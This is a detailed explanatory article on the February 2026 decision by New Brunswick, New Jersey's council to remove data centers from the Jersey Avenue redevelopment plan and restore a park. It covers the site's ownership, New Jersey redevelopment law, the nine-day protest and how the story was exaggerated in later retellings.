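# The cancelled AI data center in New Brunswick, New Jersey, and the protest against it

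## The city, the site and the planned data center

On 18 February 2026, the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted 5–0 to ban data centers from a 22-acre redevelopment site along Jersey Avenue and to require a public park there. A data center is a building that houses computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. Residents had learned only nine days earlier that a 27,000-square-foot data center might be built on the site, and hundreds of them came to City Hall to object. A video of protesters cheering the council's decision spread far beyond the city. By April, activists around the United States were asking the organizers how they had succeeded, according to an Agence France-Presse story in the Taipei Times.

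### New Brunswick and Jersey Avenue

New Brunswick is a small, crowded city in central New Jersey, about 40 miles from New York City. It covers a little over five square miles, and Data USA's *New Brunswick, NJ* lists its 2024 population as 56,345 and its median age as 24.8. The median age is low because the largest campus of Rutgers University, the state university, straddles New Brunswick and neighboring Piscataway and has about 44,000 students.

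New Brunswick is poor, especially by New Jersey's standards. Its median household income was $65,810 in 2024, which is 18 percent below the national median, according to America by Numbers' *New Brunswick, New Jersey*. It is also about a third below the $98,000 that the New York Fed's *New Brunswick Metro Area* gives for the whole state in 2023. The city's poverty rate is 32 percent. Students with little income probably account for part of that figure, but hardly all of it. Anne Norris, a resident of 16 years, argued that the new development should include more affordable housing. She said that her children did not pay for lunch in the city's public schools because so many families were below the poverty line, according to Magic 98.3's *New Brunswick Scraps AI Data Center Plan, Greenlights Park and 600 Apartments* (2026).

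The city is 54.6 percent Hispanic, and Agence France-Presse described the community around Jersey Avenue as heavily Hispanic. A 23-year-old told the agency it was a working-class neighborhood, far from the offices, hospitals and university buildings of the richer city center. Several people at the February meeting pointed out that this part of the city has very few parks, which helps to explain why the council's promise of one was so popular.

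The site lies on the southeastern side of Jersey Avenue, between Sandford Street and Mitchell Avenue, according to *Local Officials Reject Proposed Data Center in New Brunswick, New Jersey* (Oladimeji, 2026). An automotive plant once stood there. A railway line runs along one side and there are homes on the other. *New Brunswick City Council cancels proposed data center*, a report by the Rutgers student radio station WRSU, adds that a middle school is next door. The city officially calls the land the Jersey-Sandford Redevelopment Plan Area, though most news reports used the address 100 Jersey Avenue. The city said the area held "unsafe, dilapidated, obsolescent, vacant and abandoned structures". Crews had begun clearing it by the day of the vote, and rubble was still there in April.

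Knapp (2026) writes in *New Brunswick rejects data center plan following public backlash* that the city had tried for years to revive the site, and the protesters also wanted something built there. They disagreed with the city about what to build.

### The 2020 plan, the unpaid loan and the new owner

In New Jersey, a municipality can adopt a redevelopment plan that sets what a developer may build in a designated area. The plan for the Jersey Avenue site has had two versions. Most of what the public knows about them, and about who owns the land, comes from *New Brunswick Residents Win Fight Against Data Center as Jersey Avenue Redevelopment*, an article by the real estate news site Jersey Digs. The site searched county deeds and obtained the text of the new plan through an open records request.

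Under the first version of the plan, which dates from 2020, the city's housing authority chose Jersey Ave NB Urban Renewal LLC as the redeveloper. The company was to invest $170 million in three buildings with about 220 apartments, 146,000 square feet of offices, 18,000 square feet of coworking space, 8,000 square feet of shops and 1,160 parking spaces. The plan also required a public park. In 2022 the city and the developer agreed on a long-term tax exemption for the project.

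None of it was built. The land's owners at the time, several companies from Lakewood, New Jersey, did not repay a $27.8 million debt that fell due in March 2023. In September 2025 they transferred the properties at 90, 100, 120 and 298 Jersey Avenue to Amzak Capital Management, an investment firm in Boca Raton, Florida, through a deed in lieu of foreclosure. Under such a deed, a borrower who cannot pay gives the property to the lender, and both avoid a foreclosure case in court.

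Amzak seems to have acquired the land as a creditor with a bad loan, rather than as a technology company looking for a place to put servers. With $27.8 million tied up in 22 acres, or about $1.3 million an acre, it had good reason to want a plan that would make the site earn money, and the offices planned for much of the earlier project had not been built after five years. This is an inference from the deed, since Amzak did not answer questions from Jersey Digs. Neither the firm nor the city has made clear who is leading the redevelopment.

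The second version of the plan reached the council in early February 2026. It had three times as many apartments as the first, in buildings of up to four stories on the northern part of the site. The southern part was for commercial use, including small warehouses for small businesses and start-ups. The plan no longer required a park, and it now allowed data centers.

Magic 98.3 and most other outlets reported 600 apartments, but the text of the plan that Jersey Digs obtained lists 660, of which 10 percent would be affordable housing. The plan is the better authority, and 600 looks like a rounding of its figure. The plan is a conceptual outline that gives no square footage for any building, so the widely quoted figure of 27,000 square feet for the data center cannot have come from it.

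Ben Dziobek leads the Climate Revolution Action Network, a youth climate group that helped organize the protest. On the afternoon before the vote, *City Council in New Brunswick is getting pushback on AI data center* (Keating, 2026) quoted him complaining that the data center had been "slipped into" a project that was "supposed to be housing and parks". He was right that the data center was a new addition and that the older plan had required a park, but that plan was not mainly housing and parks. Its offices alone would have had more than five times the floor area of the data center.

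The only explanation on record for why the city wanted a data center there comes from Dan Dominguez, the city's planning director, and the reports of what he told the council are not entirely consistent. According to Jersey Digs, he said the data center was in the plan because of the economics of redeveloping the site. *Big Tech wants more data centers* (2026), Business News Orange County's repost of a Business Insider article, says he told the council that it was there to "diversify the commercial development site" and was "not critical to the project". Perhaps the data center would have helped the project's finances without being essential to them. He was also speaking on the night the city gave the idea up, when there was no longer any reason to stress how much money it would have brought in.

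### What a data center is and how to measure one

A data center houses computers, called servers, that store and process information for people elsewhere. Streaming, banking, online shopping and social media all run on them. The servers stand in racks, in halls that take up only part of the building. The rest holds transformers, cooling machinery, and batteries and backup generators in case the grid fails. The cooling is needed because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat.

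New Jersey has had data centers for a long time. NJEDA's *Data Center Development Thrives in New Jersey*, an announcement by the state's economic development authority that cites a 2007 market report, counted 6 million square feet of data center space in the state years before ChatGPT was released. The officials in it clearly welcomed more data centers. The state now has about eighty.

An AI data center trains AI models or runs them for users. It may look like any other data center from the street, but its racks hold specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that perform many calculations in parallel. A rack of the latest GPUs can draw ten or more times as much power as a rack of ordinary servers, so an AI data center needs heavier electrical equipment and stronger cooling for the same floor space. Many data centers handle both AI and ordinary computing, so the label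 describes how tenants use a building more than the building itself.

A data center's size is commonly measured by floor area or in megawatts. Floor area is what a planning board and the neighbors see, while the industry prefers megawatts. A megawatt is one million watts, and it measures the rate at which a building uses electricity. A data center that draws one megawatt around the clock uses 8,760 megawatt-hours in a year.

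A data center's floor area is a poor guide to its power capacity. QTS bought a 360,000-square-foot data center in nearby Piscataway that, according to CommercialSearch, had 18 megawatts of capacity for its computers. Only 88,000 square feet, about a quarter of the building, was server floor. That comes to 50 watts per square foot of the building, or about 200 per square foot of server floor. QTS planned to add 8 megawatts there, which would have raised the capacity by more than 40 percent without enlarging the building.

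A data center in New Brunswick would depend on two organizations for its electricity. Public Service Electric and Gas (PSE&G), the utility that delivers it, owns the local wires and substations. Anyone who wants several megawatts at one address has to find out from PSE&G whether the network can carry them. PJM operates the high-voltage grid and the wholesale electricity market for New Jersey, twelve other states and Washington, D.C. The companies that supply homes and businesses buy electricity from power plants in that market. They also pay the plants a capacity price, a charge for being available when demand peaks, and pass it on to customers. Part of a household's electricity bill pays for PSE&G's local network, and part depends on supply and demand across the whole PJM region.

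### How big the New Brunswick data center would have been

The 27,000-square-foot building would have covered about six-tenths of an acre, or 3 percent of the site, if it had a single story. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the park would go where the data center would have stood, but the amended plan requires four acres of park, more than six times the building's floor area.

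It was also small for a data center. Magic 98.3 reported that the average one in New Jersey is more than 400 percent larger, which, taken literally, means at least 135,000 square feet. The data center under construction in Vineland, in southern New Jersey, has 2.4 million square feet and a planned capacity of 300 megawatts, according to *What Does the New Data Center Approved in Vineland Mean*, an article in the Rutgers–Camden student newspaper, The Gleaner.

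Nobody has published the power demand of the New Brunswick building, and every claim about its effect on electricity bills depends on that number. As a rough estimate, its 27,000 square feet would need about 1.4 megawatts at the Piscataway ratio of 50 watts per square foot, or about 3.4 megawatts at the Vineland ratio of 125. Demand could in principle exceed 10 megawatts if the owner filled the server halls with the newest AI racks and PSE&G could deliver that much power.

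An opinion column in The Jersey Vindicator equates 600 megawatts with the electricity use of 350,000 homes, or a little under 600 homes per megawatt. At that rate, the New Brunswick data center would have used as much electricity as 800 to 2,000 homes. That is about one percent of the figure for the Vineland data center, but probably more than the 660 apartments in the rest of the Jersey Avenue project combined.

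It is unknown whether the data center would have been used for AI. Journalists called it an AI data center in headlines, as did many of the protesters. The city's statement and Dominguez's remarks to the council refer only to a "data center", and the plan lists data centers as a permitted use without distinguishing AI from other uses. Keating's report for the television channel News 12 New Jersey has "AI data center" in its title, but its examples of what the computers do are social media, shopping, banking and streaming. No operator or tenant ever came forward. The Kazma family, whose money Amzak invests, has interests in telecommunications as well as real estate. That would fit an ordinary network facility at least as well as an AI one, but it is weak evidence for either. A small building near a large university and several hospitals could have attracted many kinds of customers. Nothing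 the city or the owner has released supports the AI label, which seems to have come from the national argument over data centers.

### Whether anyone had proposed it

Accounts differ on whether there was a data center project to cancel. Food & Water Watch's *New Brunswick City Council Rejects Data Center* (2026), a press release from an environmental group that campaigned against the plan, reports that the city had disclosed a developer's plans for a data center of 27,000 square feet. Agence France-Presse named Amzak as the company that had planned to build there. Business Insider, however, reported that no data center had yet been proposed and that residents were reacting to the possibility of one. Tech Newsday's *New Jersey city blocks data center, opts for park* (2026) also says nobody had filed a formal proposal, but the article appears to draw on Business Insider, so it adds little independent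 support.

The city's statement called the inclusion of the data center "uncertain", because someone would first have had to demonstrate the need for it and get PSE&G's approval. Knapp likewise reports that officials said the data center had not been finalized.

Each party had a reason to describe the data center as it did. Food & Water Watch has called for a national moratorium on new data centers since October 2025, and stopping a real project helps that campaign more than removing a line from a planning document. The city was backing down, which would be less embarrassing if the data center had been only a tentative idea.

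But the two versions can be reconciled. The redevelopment plan gives no square footage for any building, so if officials were talking about 27,000 square feet, somebody must have sketched a building of that size or at least set aside space for one. There were therefore plans in the everyday sense, but no formal proposal, because a developer proposes a specific building to a planning board by submitting a site plan, and the owner of the Jersey Avenue land had not yet submitted one for any part of the project. Most likely, in February 2026 a developer had a concept for a building of a particular size and the city had permitted it in the redevelopment plan, but an application to build was still some way off. Agence France-Presse may well be correct that Amzak had planned the complex, but the firm has not confirmed it.

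The building's electrical load, generators and cooling equipment would normally have come up with the site plan. When residents heard about the data center on 9 February, the only figure they had was its floor area.

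## How a redevelopment plan allows or forbids a data center

The council could drop the data center in one evening because the plan that would have allowed it was not yet law. A New Jersey ordinance needs two votes, and the council had taken only the first when residents heard about the data center on 9 February. Data centers were one of the uses listed in a draft, and there was no permit to revoke or contract to break.

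New Jersey towns write redevelopment plans under the Local Redevelopment and Housing Law, a 1992 statute for bringing run-down land back into use. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Powers of municipality, planning board* (2023), the council decides, and the planning board investigates and advises.

### Designating the area

A town starts by designating the land for redevelopment. The council passes a resolution asking the planning board to investigate whether the area meets the legal criteria. The board draws a map, holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and the council decides by a second resolution. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Investigation for determination as redevelopment area, public hearing, notice* (2023), the town must advertise the hearing in a newspaper once a week for two consecutive weeks. It must also write to every owner of land inside the area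 at least ten days ahead, but not to nearby residents outside the area.

The city must have designated the Jersey-Sandford area for redevelopment by 2020, when the area's first plan appeared, because a town cannot adopt a redevelopment plan for land it has not designated. In February 2026, the city described the site's structures as "dilapidated" and "obsolescent" and said they had "blighted the neighborhood", which closely follows the wording of the law. A redevelopment area counts as a "blighted area" under the state constitution, and towns have special powers in such areas, including the power to grant long tax exemptions like the one New Brunswick agreed to in 2022.

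### What a plan does to the zoning

Ordinary zoning divides a town into districts and lists what owners may build in each. A redevelopment plan does the same for one designated area, usually in more detail. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Adoption of redevelopment plan* (2023) requires a plan to set out the proposed land uses and building requirements, arrangements for rehousing anyone who has to move, any property the town intends to acquire, and places to charge electric vehicles. The plan must also explain how the project fits local goals for traffic, parks and public utilities. It does not have to estimate how much electricity or water a use would consume, so it can allow data centers without anyone having calculated how much one would need.

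A redevelopment plan can either replace the older zoning or act as an overlay on it. If it replaces the zoning, the town also amends its zoning map, and the plan determines which uses are allowed. If it is an overlay, an owner can usually choose to build under either the plan or the older zoning. So if a council removes data centers from an overlay plan, an owner may still be able to build one where the older zoning allows it.

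The Jersey-Sandford plan probably superseded the old zoning rules. Magic 98.3 described the 22 acres as "zoned as" the redevelopment plan area, and WRSU wrote that the land was "originally zoned" for a mix of commercial and residential uses. This wording suggests that the plan replaced the old rules, but it is not a legal finding.

A permitted use is one that an owner can apply to build without first asking for a change in the rules or an exception from them. The owner still needs the planning board to approve a site plan, which the board checks against the standards in force for such things as drainage, access and parking. The board cannot reject a building that meets those standards merely because its members or the neighbors dislike the use, since the council has already allowed that use in the plan. Opponents of a data center therefore have a much better chance of stopping it at the vote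 on the plan than at the hearing on the site plan, even though they have far less detail to examine at that stage.

A redevelopment plan can permit many more uses than anyone intends to build. On the same night as the Jersey Avenue vote, the council adopted a plan for two parcels belonging to the Antioch Christian Church, which wanted about 60 apartments, a corner store and a new church building. Jersey Digs' *Antioch Church Redevelopment Plan in New Brunswick Moves Forward* lists laboratories, high-tech light industry, schools and exhibition space among the permitted uses for the commercial part. Presumably nobody expects a laboratory there. Planners list many uses so that an owner can change plans or sell without having to return to the council. The inclusion of data centers in the Jersey Avenue plan was therefore, on its own, weak evidence that anyone was about to build one.

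Before the site plan, the town normally chooses a redeveloper, the company that will carry out the project, and negotiates an agreement with it. The council can do this itself or assign it to a body such as a housing authority, but each project can have only one such public body. New Brunswick's housing authority chose the redeveloper in 2020. If a town has doubts about a use, it can still negotiate over it at this stage, but the company can cite the adopted plan that allows it.

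### First reading and the planning board

The council passed the ordinance for the new Jersey Avenue plan on first reading on 4 February. Jersey Digs found that the plan's text was not public at that point.

This was probably lawful. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Procedure for passage; "governing body" defined* (2023) allows a council to hold the first reading of an ordinance "by title", meaning that it reads out the ordinance's name and votes. The public's rights begin after that vote. The town must publish a notice in a newspaper at least a week before the final vote, with a short statement of the ordinance's purpose and directions for getting a free copy. At least ten days must pass between the first reading and the final vote. At the second reading, anyone interested may speak, and residents may ask questions.

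The earliest lawful date for the final vote was therefore 14 February, and the council scheduled it for the 18th. That is quick for a plan covering 22 acres and 660 apartments, but it does not look like special treatment for a data center. The Antioch church plan also had its first reading on 4 February and its final vote on 18 February. The planning department released the text of the church plan one week before adoption, so around 11 February. If it handled both plans alike, residents had about a week to read the Jersey Avenue plan. Ben Dziobek's charge that someone had "slipped" the data center into the project seems wrong if it implies an unusual maneuver. But the complaint that residents had little chance to find out is fair, and it applies to New Brunswick's redevelopment plans in general. Charlie Kratovil, the editor of the local news site New Brunswick Today and an organizer for Food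 & Water Watch, made the same complaint about the church plan, telling the council that "people usually don't find out about them until they see the construction start".

Environmental groups elsewhere in the state had raised the same objection. Grace (2026) argued in *Data Centers Invading NJ Through Redevelopment Loophole*, a page of the Pinelands Alliance, which campaigns to protect a large forest region in southern New Jersey, that towns were deciding on data centers quietly and early, "often through redevelopment designations that bypass standard notice requirements". She is right about the effect, but the gap is in the notice for the redevelopment plan. The designation itself comes with a good deal of notice, as described above. When a New Jersey town changes the ordinary zoning of a district, it generally has to write to the owners of property within 200 feet. For a redevelopment plan,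 or any later amendment to one, the statute expressly requires no notice beyond what every ordinance gets.

In New Brunswick the two stages were also at least five years apart. Nobody reading any notice the city gave when it designated the land could have guessed that a data center would follow. When one did, the only notice required was a newspaper advertisement.

Between the two readings, the planning board has 45 days to review the plan and send the council a report. The report must identify anything in the plan that conflicts with the town's master plan, the long-term document that guides its zoning. The council can reject the board's advice, but it must record its reasons in the minutes. New Brunswick's board took up the plan on 9 February, five days after the first reading. Food & Water Watch says the data center was disclosed nine days before the vote, which suggests that the public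 learned of it at this meeting.

It is less clear what the board recommended. The best clue is a video title, "Planning Board Recommends Changes to Failed Jersey Ave. Plan", which appears in *New Brunswick Planning Board Meeting 2 9 2026*, an automatically generated web page of very low quality. The most natural reading is that the "failed" plan is the one from 2020 and the "changes" are the whole new version, including data centers. But the title could also mean that the board wanted changes to the draft. The city later thanked the planning board and the public for their "input", which fits the second reading slightly better, though officials thank planning boards for many reasons.

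### The amendment of 18 February

On 18 February, the council voted 5–0 to amend the plan, heard public comment, and then voted 5–0 to adopt the ordinance as amended. All five members of the council supported both motions.

Dan Dominguez, the city's planning director, asked the council to amend the plan "to remove data centers as a permitted use" and restore the earlier plan's park requirement, according to Business News Orange County. The mayor can veto ordinances in New Brunswick, but there was no prospect of a veto because the mayor's staff had proposed the change.

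Some reports are confusing because two different things were called an amendment that night. The ordinance was an amendment to the 2020 plan that would have allowed data centers, and Dominguez requested an amendment to the ordinance that took them out. The Central Jerseyan, quoted in The Daily PoliticusUSA's *A Win Against Big Tech*, described council members debating an amendment that "would have permitted data centers as a principal use" while speakers urged them to reject it. That is a fair description of the ordinance before the meeting, but according to Knapp and Jersey Digs, the council had already removed data centers from it by the time the public spoke. "Principal use" means that a data center could have been the main business of a lot, unlike a server room inside an office building, which is normally just part of the office.

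The administration mostly argued that removing the data center would do no harm. Dominguez called it a way to diversify the commercial part of the site and "not critical to the project". In the statement that Magic 98.3 quoted, the city said PSE&G would first have had to agree that a data center was needed.

The remark about PSE&G is odd, because a utility does not normally rule on whether a town needs a data center. It studies whether its wires and substations can carry a new customer's load and what it would cost to strengthen them. The redevelopment law also gives it no part in approving a plan. Perhaps the draft required such a ruling, or perhaps the city was loosely describing an ordinary load study. Either way, the obstacle already existed on 4 February, when the council passed the plan with data centers in it. PSE&G's role might have kept the building from going up, but it cannot explain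 why the city changed its mind within two weeks. The only thing known to have changed in that time was the public's reaction, and the city came close to admitting that this was the reason when it thanked the public for its input.

WRSU's report is also unclear about the park. It said that the plan again included a park, but also that the developer would "instead" pay the city toward parks in the neighborhood. These statements conflict, because a developer who has to provide a park on the site has no requirement for a payment to replace. The payment was probably part of the 4 February draft, which had dropped the park requirement and for which a contribution toward parks elsewhere would have been a natural substitute. The amendment then restored the park, and the reporter, or the statement she was summarizing, probably mixed the old and new terms. The adopted text supports this explanation,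 since it requires four acres of public park on the site, for which the redeveloper must grant an easement, a legal right for the public to use the land. The developer may also pay for other parks, but a payment cannot replace this one.

On the afternoon before the vote, Keating wrote that the project included a park alongside the data center. The draft did not require a park then, so he may have been working from a description of the older plan.

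### Whether the amended ordinance needed new notice

The council took a small legal risk by amending the ordinance and adopting it on the same night. If an amendment at second reading has the effect of "substantially altering the substance of the ordinance", the council must wait at least a week before the final vote and publish a new notice at least two days before it. Had that rule applied, the council could not have adopted the amended plan before 25 February.

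The statute does not define a substantial alteration, but the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court considered a rather similar case in *Manning v. Borough of Paramus* (1955). Paramus, a suburb in the north of the state, had introduced a zoning ordinance that listed 14 permitted uses for its special industrial districts. The council deleted one of them, a "club or private community center building", before the final vote and gave no new notice. Benjamin Manning, whose farmland the ordinance had placed in a residential district, sued to invalidate the entire ordinance, and the trial judge ruled in his favor.

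The appeal judges reversed the decision. They presumed that the ordinance was valid and required Manning to prove that the deleted use was important to it, which he could not do. There was no sign that anyone at the hearing had cared about clubs, and few owners would ever have built one. The judges also noted that the deleted clause would have given owners an extra freedom rather than a new restraint.

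New Brunswick's deletion resembles the one in *Manning* in several ways. Data centers were one use among several, the building would have covered about 3 percent of the site, and the clause was a permission. But the reasoning in *Manning* relied heavily on the lack of interest in the deleted use, while in New Brunswick, hundreds of people had come because of it. The council also imposed a large restraint by requiring the owner to give the public the use of four of the 22 acres as a park. A challenger could have reasonably argued that these changes altered the substance of the plan, and the park looks like a stronger ground for that argument than the data center.

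Someone who disliked the apartments might have wanted to make that argument, but it is hard to see who else would have. Amzak, which owns the land, lost both the data center and the four acres. But if a court had struck down the ordinance, the site would have gone back to the 2020 plan, which also required a park and allowed only a third as many apartments. Opponents of the data center had no reason to sue over its removal.

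The usual deadline for such a suit is 45 days, which would have run out in early April. Courts sometimes make exceptions. *In the Land Use Context Strict Compliance with Statutory Notice Requirements*, an article by the New Jersey law firm Cole Schotz, describes a case in which a citizens' group sued long after the deadline and the Appellate Division voided a zoning amendment because the town had given defective notice. No challenge to the Jersey Avenue ordinance has come to light. Even a successful one would not have revived the data center, because the older plan did not provide for it.

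### Why the data center was cheap to give up

Data centers were never a permitted use at the site, although many news reports described the council as removing them from the permitted uses. The draft that passed first reading would have allowed them, but a first reading does not change the law. The council removed them before the draft took effect, so nobody lost an existing right.

In New Jersey, the rules in force on the day a developer submits an application generally govern it, even if the town changes them afterward. A company that had submitted a complete application while the plan allowed a data center could have insisted on being judged under that plan. It would also have had a reason to fight the change, having already spent money on engineers and lawyers. Amzak had not submitted an application. Monroe Township, in southern New Jersey, removed data centers as a permitted use in April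 2026 while a developer's application was pending, and the developer sued on twenty counts, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck.

The rest of the project, the apartments and small warehouses, could go ahead without the data center. If the council had voted down the whole ordinance, it would have lost the 660 apartments, so amending the plan was the obvious way to satisfy the crowd and keep nearly everything the city wanted.

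For the owner, the park was probably the bigger concession. At the price per acre implied by the unpaid loan, the park's four acres are worth about $5 million. But when Amzak took over the site, the 2020 plan, which included the park, was still in force. Amzak lost the improvement on that plan it had hoped for, and it kept the extra apartments.

The council had passed the plan with data centers in it on 4 February, and without the protest it would very likely have passed it again two weeks later. But the city could grant the protesters' request without giving up much, so their success is weak evidence about what would happen in a town where a company had already filed an application, or where the data center was the whole project.

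### What the decision covers

The amendment removed data centers from the permitted uses in the draft plan for a 22-acre area. It also restored the older plan's requirement that the developer provide a public park.

The council did not ban data centers throughout New Brunswick. Whether a developer could build one on another property would depend on that property's zoning, which the ordinance did not change. Other towns have also handled single-site and wider bans separately. Monroe Township's council first drafted an ordinance to remove data centers from one redevelopment site and planned a town-wide ban to follow, according to *Data Center in Monroe Twp. Shuttered Before Development Starts* (Zaffarese, 2026). Jersey City voted in August 2026 to bar new data centers from its industrial zones, which required amending its general land development ordinance, according to the local news site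 HudPost.

The council had no developer's application to turn down, although "rejected" and "canceled" were the usual words in headlines. The planning board would have decided on any application.

The decision does not bind later councils. A redevelopment plan is an ordinary ordinance, and a council can amend it as often as it likes. To allow data centers on Jersey Avenue again, a future council would need another review by the planning board, two readings at least ten days apart, and three votes out of five. It would have to advertise the change in a newspaper but would not have to write to the neighbors.

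## The nine-day campaign, the council meeting and the video

Opponents of the data center had only nine days to build a protest between the planning board's meeting on 9 February and the council's final vote. It helped that some of the organizers were already campaigning against data centers elsewhere, and that they could recruit from a large university.

### The organizers and how they found out

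Ben Dziobek's Climate Revolution Action Network was the most visible of the groups. Hayes (2026), in *Nearly 100 NJ towns have banned data centers*, describes it as a "Gen-Z activist group", and it later promoted bans in other New Jersey towns. In New Brunswick, it brought demonstrators to City Hall and posted the footage that made the protest famous, while Dziobek gave interviews to television and student radio.

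Charlie Kratovil came to the campaign as Food & Water Watch's senior organizer for central New Jersey. Food & Water Watch was, by its own account, the first national group to call for a moratorium on data centers, and more than 250 organizations had joined the call by the time of the New Brunswick vote. Kratovil therefore did not have to build a case against data centers in nine days. He had also run twice against the incumbent mayor, James Cahill, which gave him another reason to want the city to lose.

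A third group, NJ Build Up Resistance Now (BURN), urged people to come and object, according to WRSU. Many Rutgers students did. Bruce Morgan, president of the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, spoke at the meeting, but it is not clear whether his branch helped recruit anyone. Some of the crowd came from outside the city, and Kratovil thanked "the surrounding communities who came out to support our efforts". He was also struck by how many young people came.

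The opponents probably heard about the data center at the planning board's meeting before they could read about it in a document. The plan does not contain the 27,000-square-foot figure that they and reporters repeated all week, so someone must have said it.

No published account names the first opponent to notice the plan. Kratovil is the obvious candidate because he edited a local news site and followed the city's redevelopment plans, but this is a guess. Most people heard much later than he would have. According to Knapp, several speakers at the council meeting complained that they had learned of the data center only days before.

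### Flyers, the campus and a possible earlier video

The fullest description of the organizers' methods is one sentence in Agence France-Presse's April story in the Taipei Times, which mentions a viral video and flyers that circulated around New Brunswick, especially at Rutgers. BURN also called on people to attend the meeting. Local television helped a little when Keating reported on News 12, hours before the meeting, that members of the Climate Revolution Action Network planned to be there.

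Flyers can reach people who wouldn't follow an environmental group online, and a campus during the spring semester is an efficient place to hand them out. The call to attend gave people something specific to do, because anyone interested had a legal right to speak before the final vote. Nobody asked the crowd how they had heard about the meeting, so there is no way to tell which method brought the most people.

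The timing of the viral video is less clear. Agence France-Presse mentions it before the flyers and the meeting, which suggests that it helped fill City Hall, but does not say who posted it, describe its content or give any figures. The only video of the New Brunswick campaign known to have reached a huge audience shows people celebrating the council's decision, so it cannot have brought anyone to the meeting.

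There are two ways to explain this. The organizers may have posted an earlier clip that did well locally, since a youth climate group with a meeting to publicize would almost certainly have posted something. Or the agency's reporters, writing seven weeks later, may have put the famous video at the wrong point in the story. Keating, Knapp, WRSU and Jersey Digs all covered the protest in more detail and much closer to the event, and none mentions a video spreading beforehand. The group probably did post an earlier video, but there is no good evidence that it went viral.

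### The evening of 18 February

The meeting was on a cold, wet Wednesday. According to WRSU, one group of demonstrators stood in front of City Hall, and the other waited at the back entrance to get in and comment on the ordinance.

Agence France-Presse put the crowd at more than 300, for a room that seats barely 80. The council limited entry, citing the fire code. Reporters that week described hundreds of people coming and "dozens" waiting outside, which does not quite fit, since a crowd of 300 would have left more than 200 without a seat. Some people may have stood elsewhere in the building or gone home. The agency gave no source for its figure, which may have come from the organizers. But the room was clearly far too small, and residents complained that people who could not get in had no proper way to hear the meeting.

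The people outside chanted against the data center as the meeting began. The Central Jerseyan, quoted by The Daily PoliticusUSA, reported that the chants could be heard in the council chamber.

The council moved the Jersey Avenue ordinance up its agenda because so many people had come to comment on it. Dan Dominguez, the planning director, then relayed the administration's request to take data centers out of the plan and put the park back. Council President Manuel Castañeda announced the cancellation before any member of the public had spoken on the ordinance, and the audience applauded.

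Magic 98.3 wrote that Castañeda made the announcement to "hundreds of people", many holding signs that read "No data center!" Most of them cannot have been in the room, and they got the news from Dziobek, who ran toward the crowd outside shouting "They canceled it! They canceled it!" The crowd cheered and took up an old protest chant, "The people, united, will never be defeated!" Dziobek then gave a short speech, swearing at Big Tech and private equity and declaring that it was "time to build communities, not data centers", according to Common Dreams. WRSU reported that less than an hour had passed.

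Dziobek was slightly early, because the council still had to hear the public and vote on the amended ordinance. But the data center was cancelled regardless of how the council voted.

With the data center dropped, several residents who had come to the hearing to oppose it told the council inside that they no longer had any comments and thanked it, Jersey Digs reported. Morgan thanked the members for "deciding to scrap what many people did not want in their neighborhoods". Dan Blanco, a resident working on a doctorate in environmental science, asked officials to work more closely with residents and university researchers on future plans. Kevin Contigo, a youth soccer coach who grew up in the city, was pleased about the park but told the council to "make sure it's for us".

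Other speakers moved on to the share of affordable apartments and the lack of notice. A few exchanges were tense, and Castañeda repeatedly had to ask people to talk about the plan and not other grievances. Outside, the demonstrators stayed to celebrate and talk about organizing further.

### The main objections

The council gave in before the public spoke, so the opponents' case against the data center is recorded mostly in interviews, a press release and scattered remarks from the hearing.

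Utility bills came up most often. Keating reported a fear that the data center could double nearby residents' electric and water bills, but he did not attribute this to anyone or give a calculation. Dziobek told him that the building's water use would be "off the charts". In a press release, the Climate Revolution Action Network listed concerns about the environment, energy, water and noise, and objected to the spread of large-scale AI infrastructure into residential areas. Business News Orange County quoted the release in its repost of the Business Insider article. According to WRSU, organizers who spoke to the crowd also raised pollution, rolling blackouts and possible health problems.

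That list could have come from a protest against almost any data center in the country. It probably had to be general, because the opponents had only the building's floor area to work from and could not have calculated its effect on anyone's bill.

A Rutgers student whom Knapp identifies only as Lauren told the council that the site was close to homes and to the campus. She called this a matter of environmental justice, the principle that poor and minority communities should not have to bear more than their share of pollution and other nuisances, and argued that infrastructure of this kind often ends up where people have the fewest resources to cope with it. Knapp also reports that residents argued that even a modest data center adds to a problem that many others are creating. This argument suited New Brunswick better than the claim about doubled bills, because it would hold even if the building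 was as small as it seemed. But it also proves less, since it applies about equally to anything else that uses a few megawatts.

Some protesters opposed the technology industry in general. John Hsu, a candidate for Congress who joined the demonstration, told WRSU that technology companies had gained undue influence in politics. But no technology company had any known connection with the site. Dziobek's attack on private equity was more accurate than his attack on Big Tech, although Amzak had come to own the land through a loan that went bad.

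### The video

The Climate Revolution Action Network posted the video of Dziobek telling the crowd the news. Oladimeji dates the post to Thursday 19 February, the day after the meeting. The caption began "This is what it looks like when communities fight back" and described the other side as "big tech and their billionaire private equity backers".

Oladimeji reported that the video had more than 300,000 likes by 21 February but did not name a platform. He probably meant Instagram, where it has more than 326,000 likes. The video also has more than 3.2 million views on X.

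The figure from X is larger but less informative. X counts a view whenever a logged-in user sees a post, even if that user scrolls straight past, and the same person can add more than one. It counts video views separately, and each requires two seconds of playback with at least half of the player on the screen. By either measure, the 3.2 million views could have come from far fewer people, many of whom may not have watched long enough to learn why the crowd was cheering.

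People choose to like a video, and each account can do so only once. The Instagram total is nearly six times the population of New Brunswick, so the great majority of the likes must have come from outside the city. The likes show that many people around the country enjoyed seeing a data center defeated. Nobody polled New Brunswick residents, and the likes are almost no help in judging how many of them opposed this one.

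The footage is good evidence that a large, delighted crowd gathered outside City Hall and that the news reached it from inside. Reporters independently described the same scene. But a campaign group chose what to post, and the decision was made in another room. Someone who saw only the video would reasonably conclude that the city had been about to build a data center and that the crowd had just stopped it. They would not learn that the building was small, that its owner had not applied to build anything, or that the ordinance also allowed 660 apartments.

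### How the story changed in the retelling

Some headlines called the project a "$1 billion data center". No known document supports that price. Jersey Digs reported no cost for the data center, and the whole 2020 project was a $170 million investment.

The figure is also implausible for a building of this size. In 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, estimated that a fully equipped AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, or $50 million to $60 million per megawatt. At that price, $1 billion would pay for 17 to 20 megawatts. The QTS data center in Piscataway has about that much capacity, but its building is 13 times as large. Someone may have taken the number from another project, since data centers costing billions were in the news every week.

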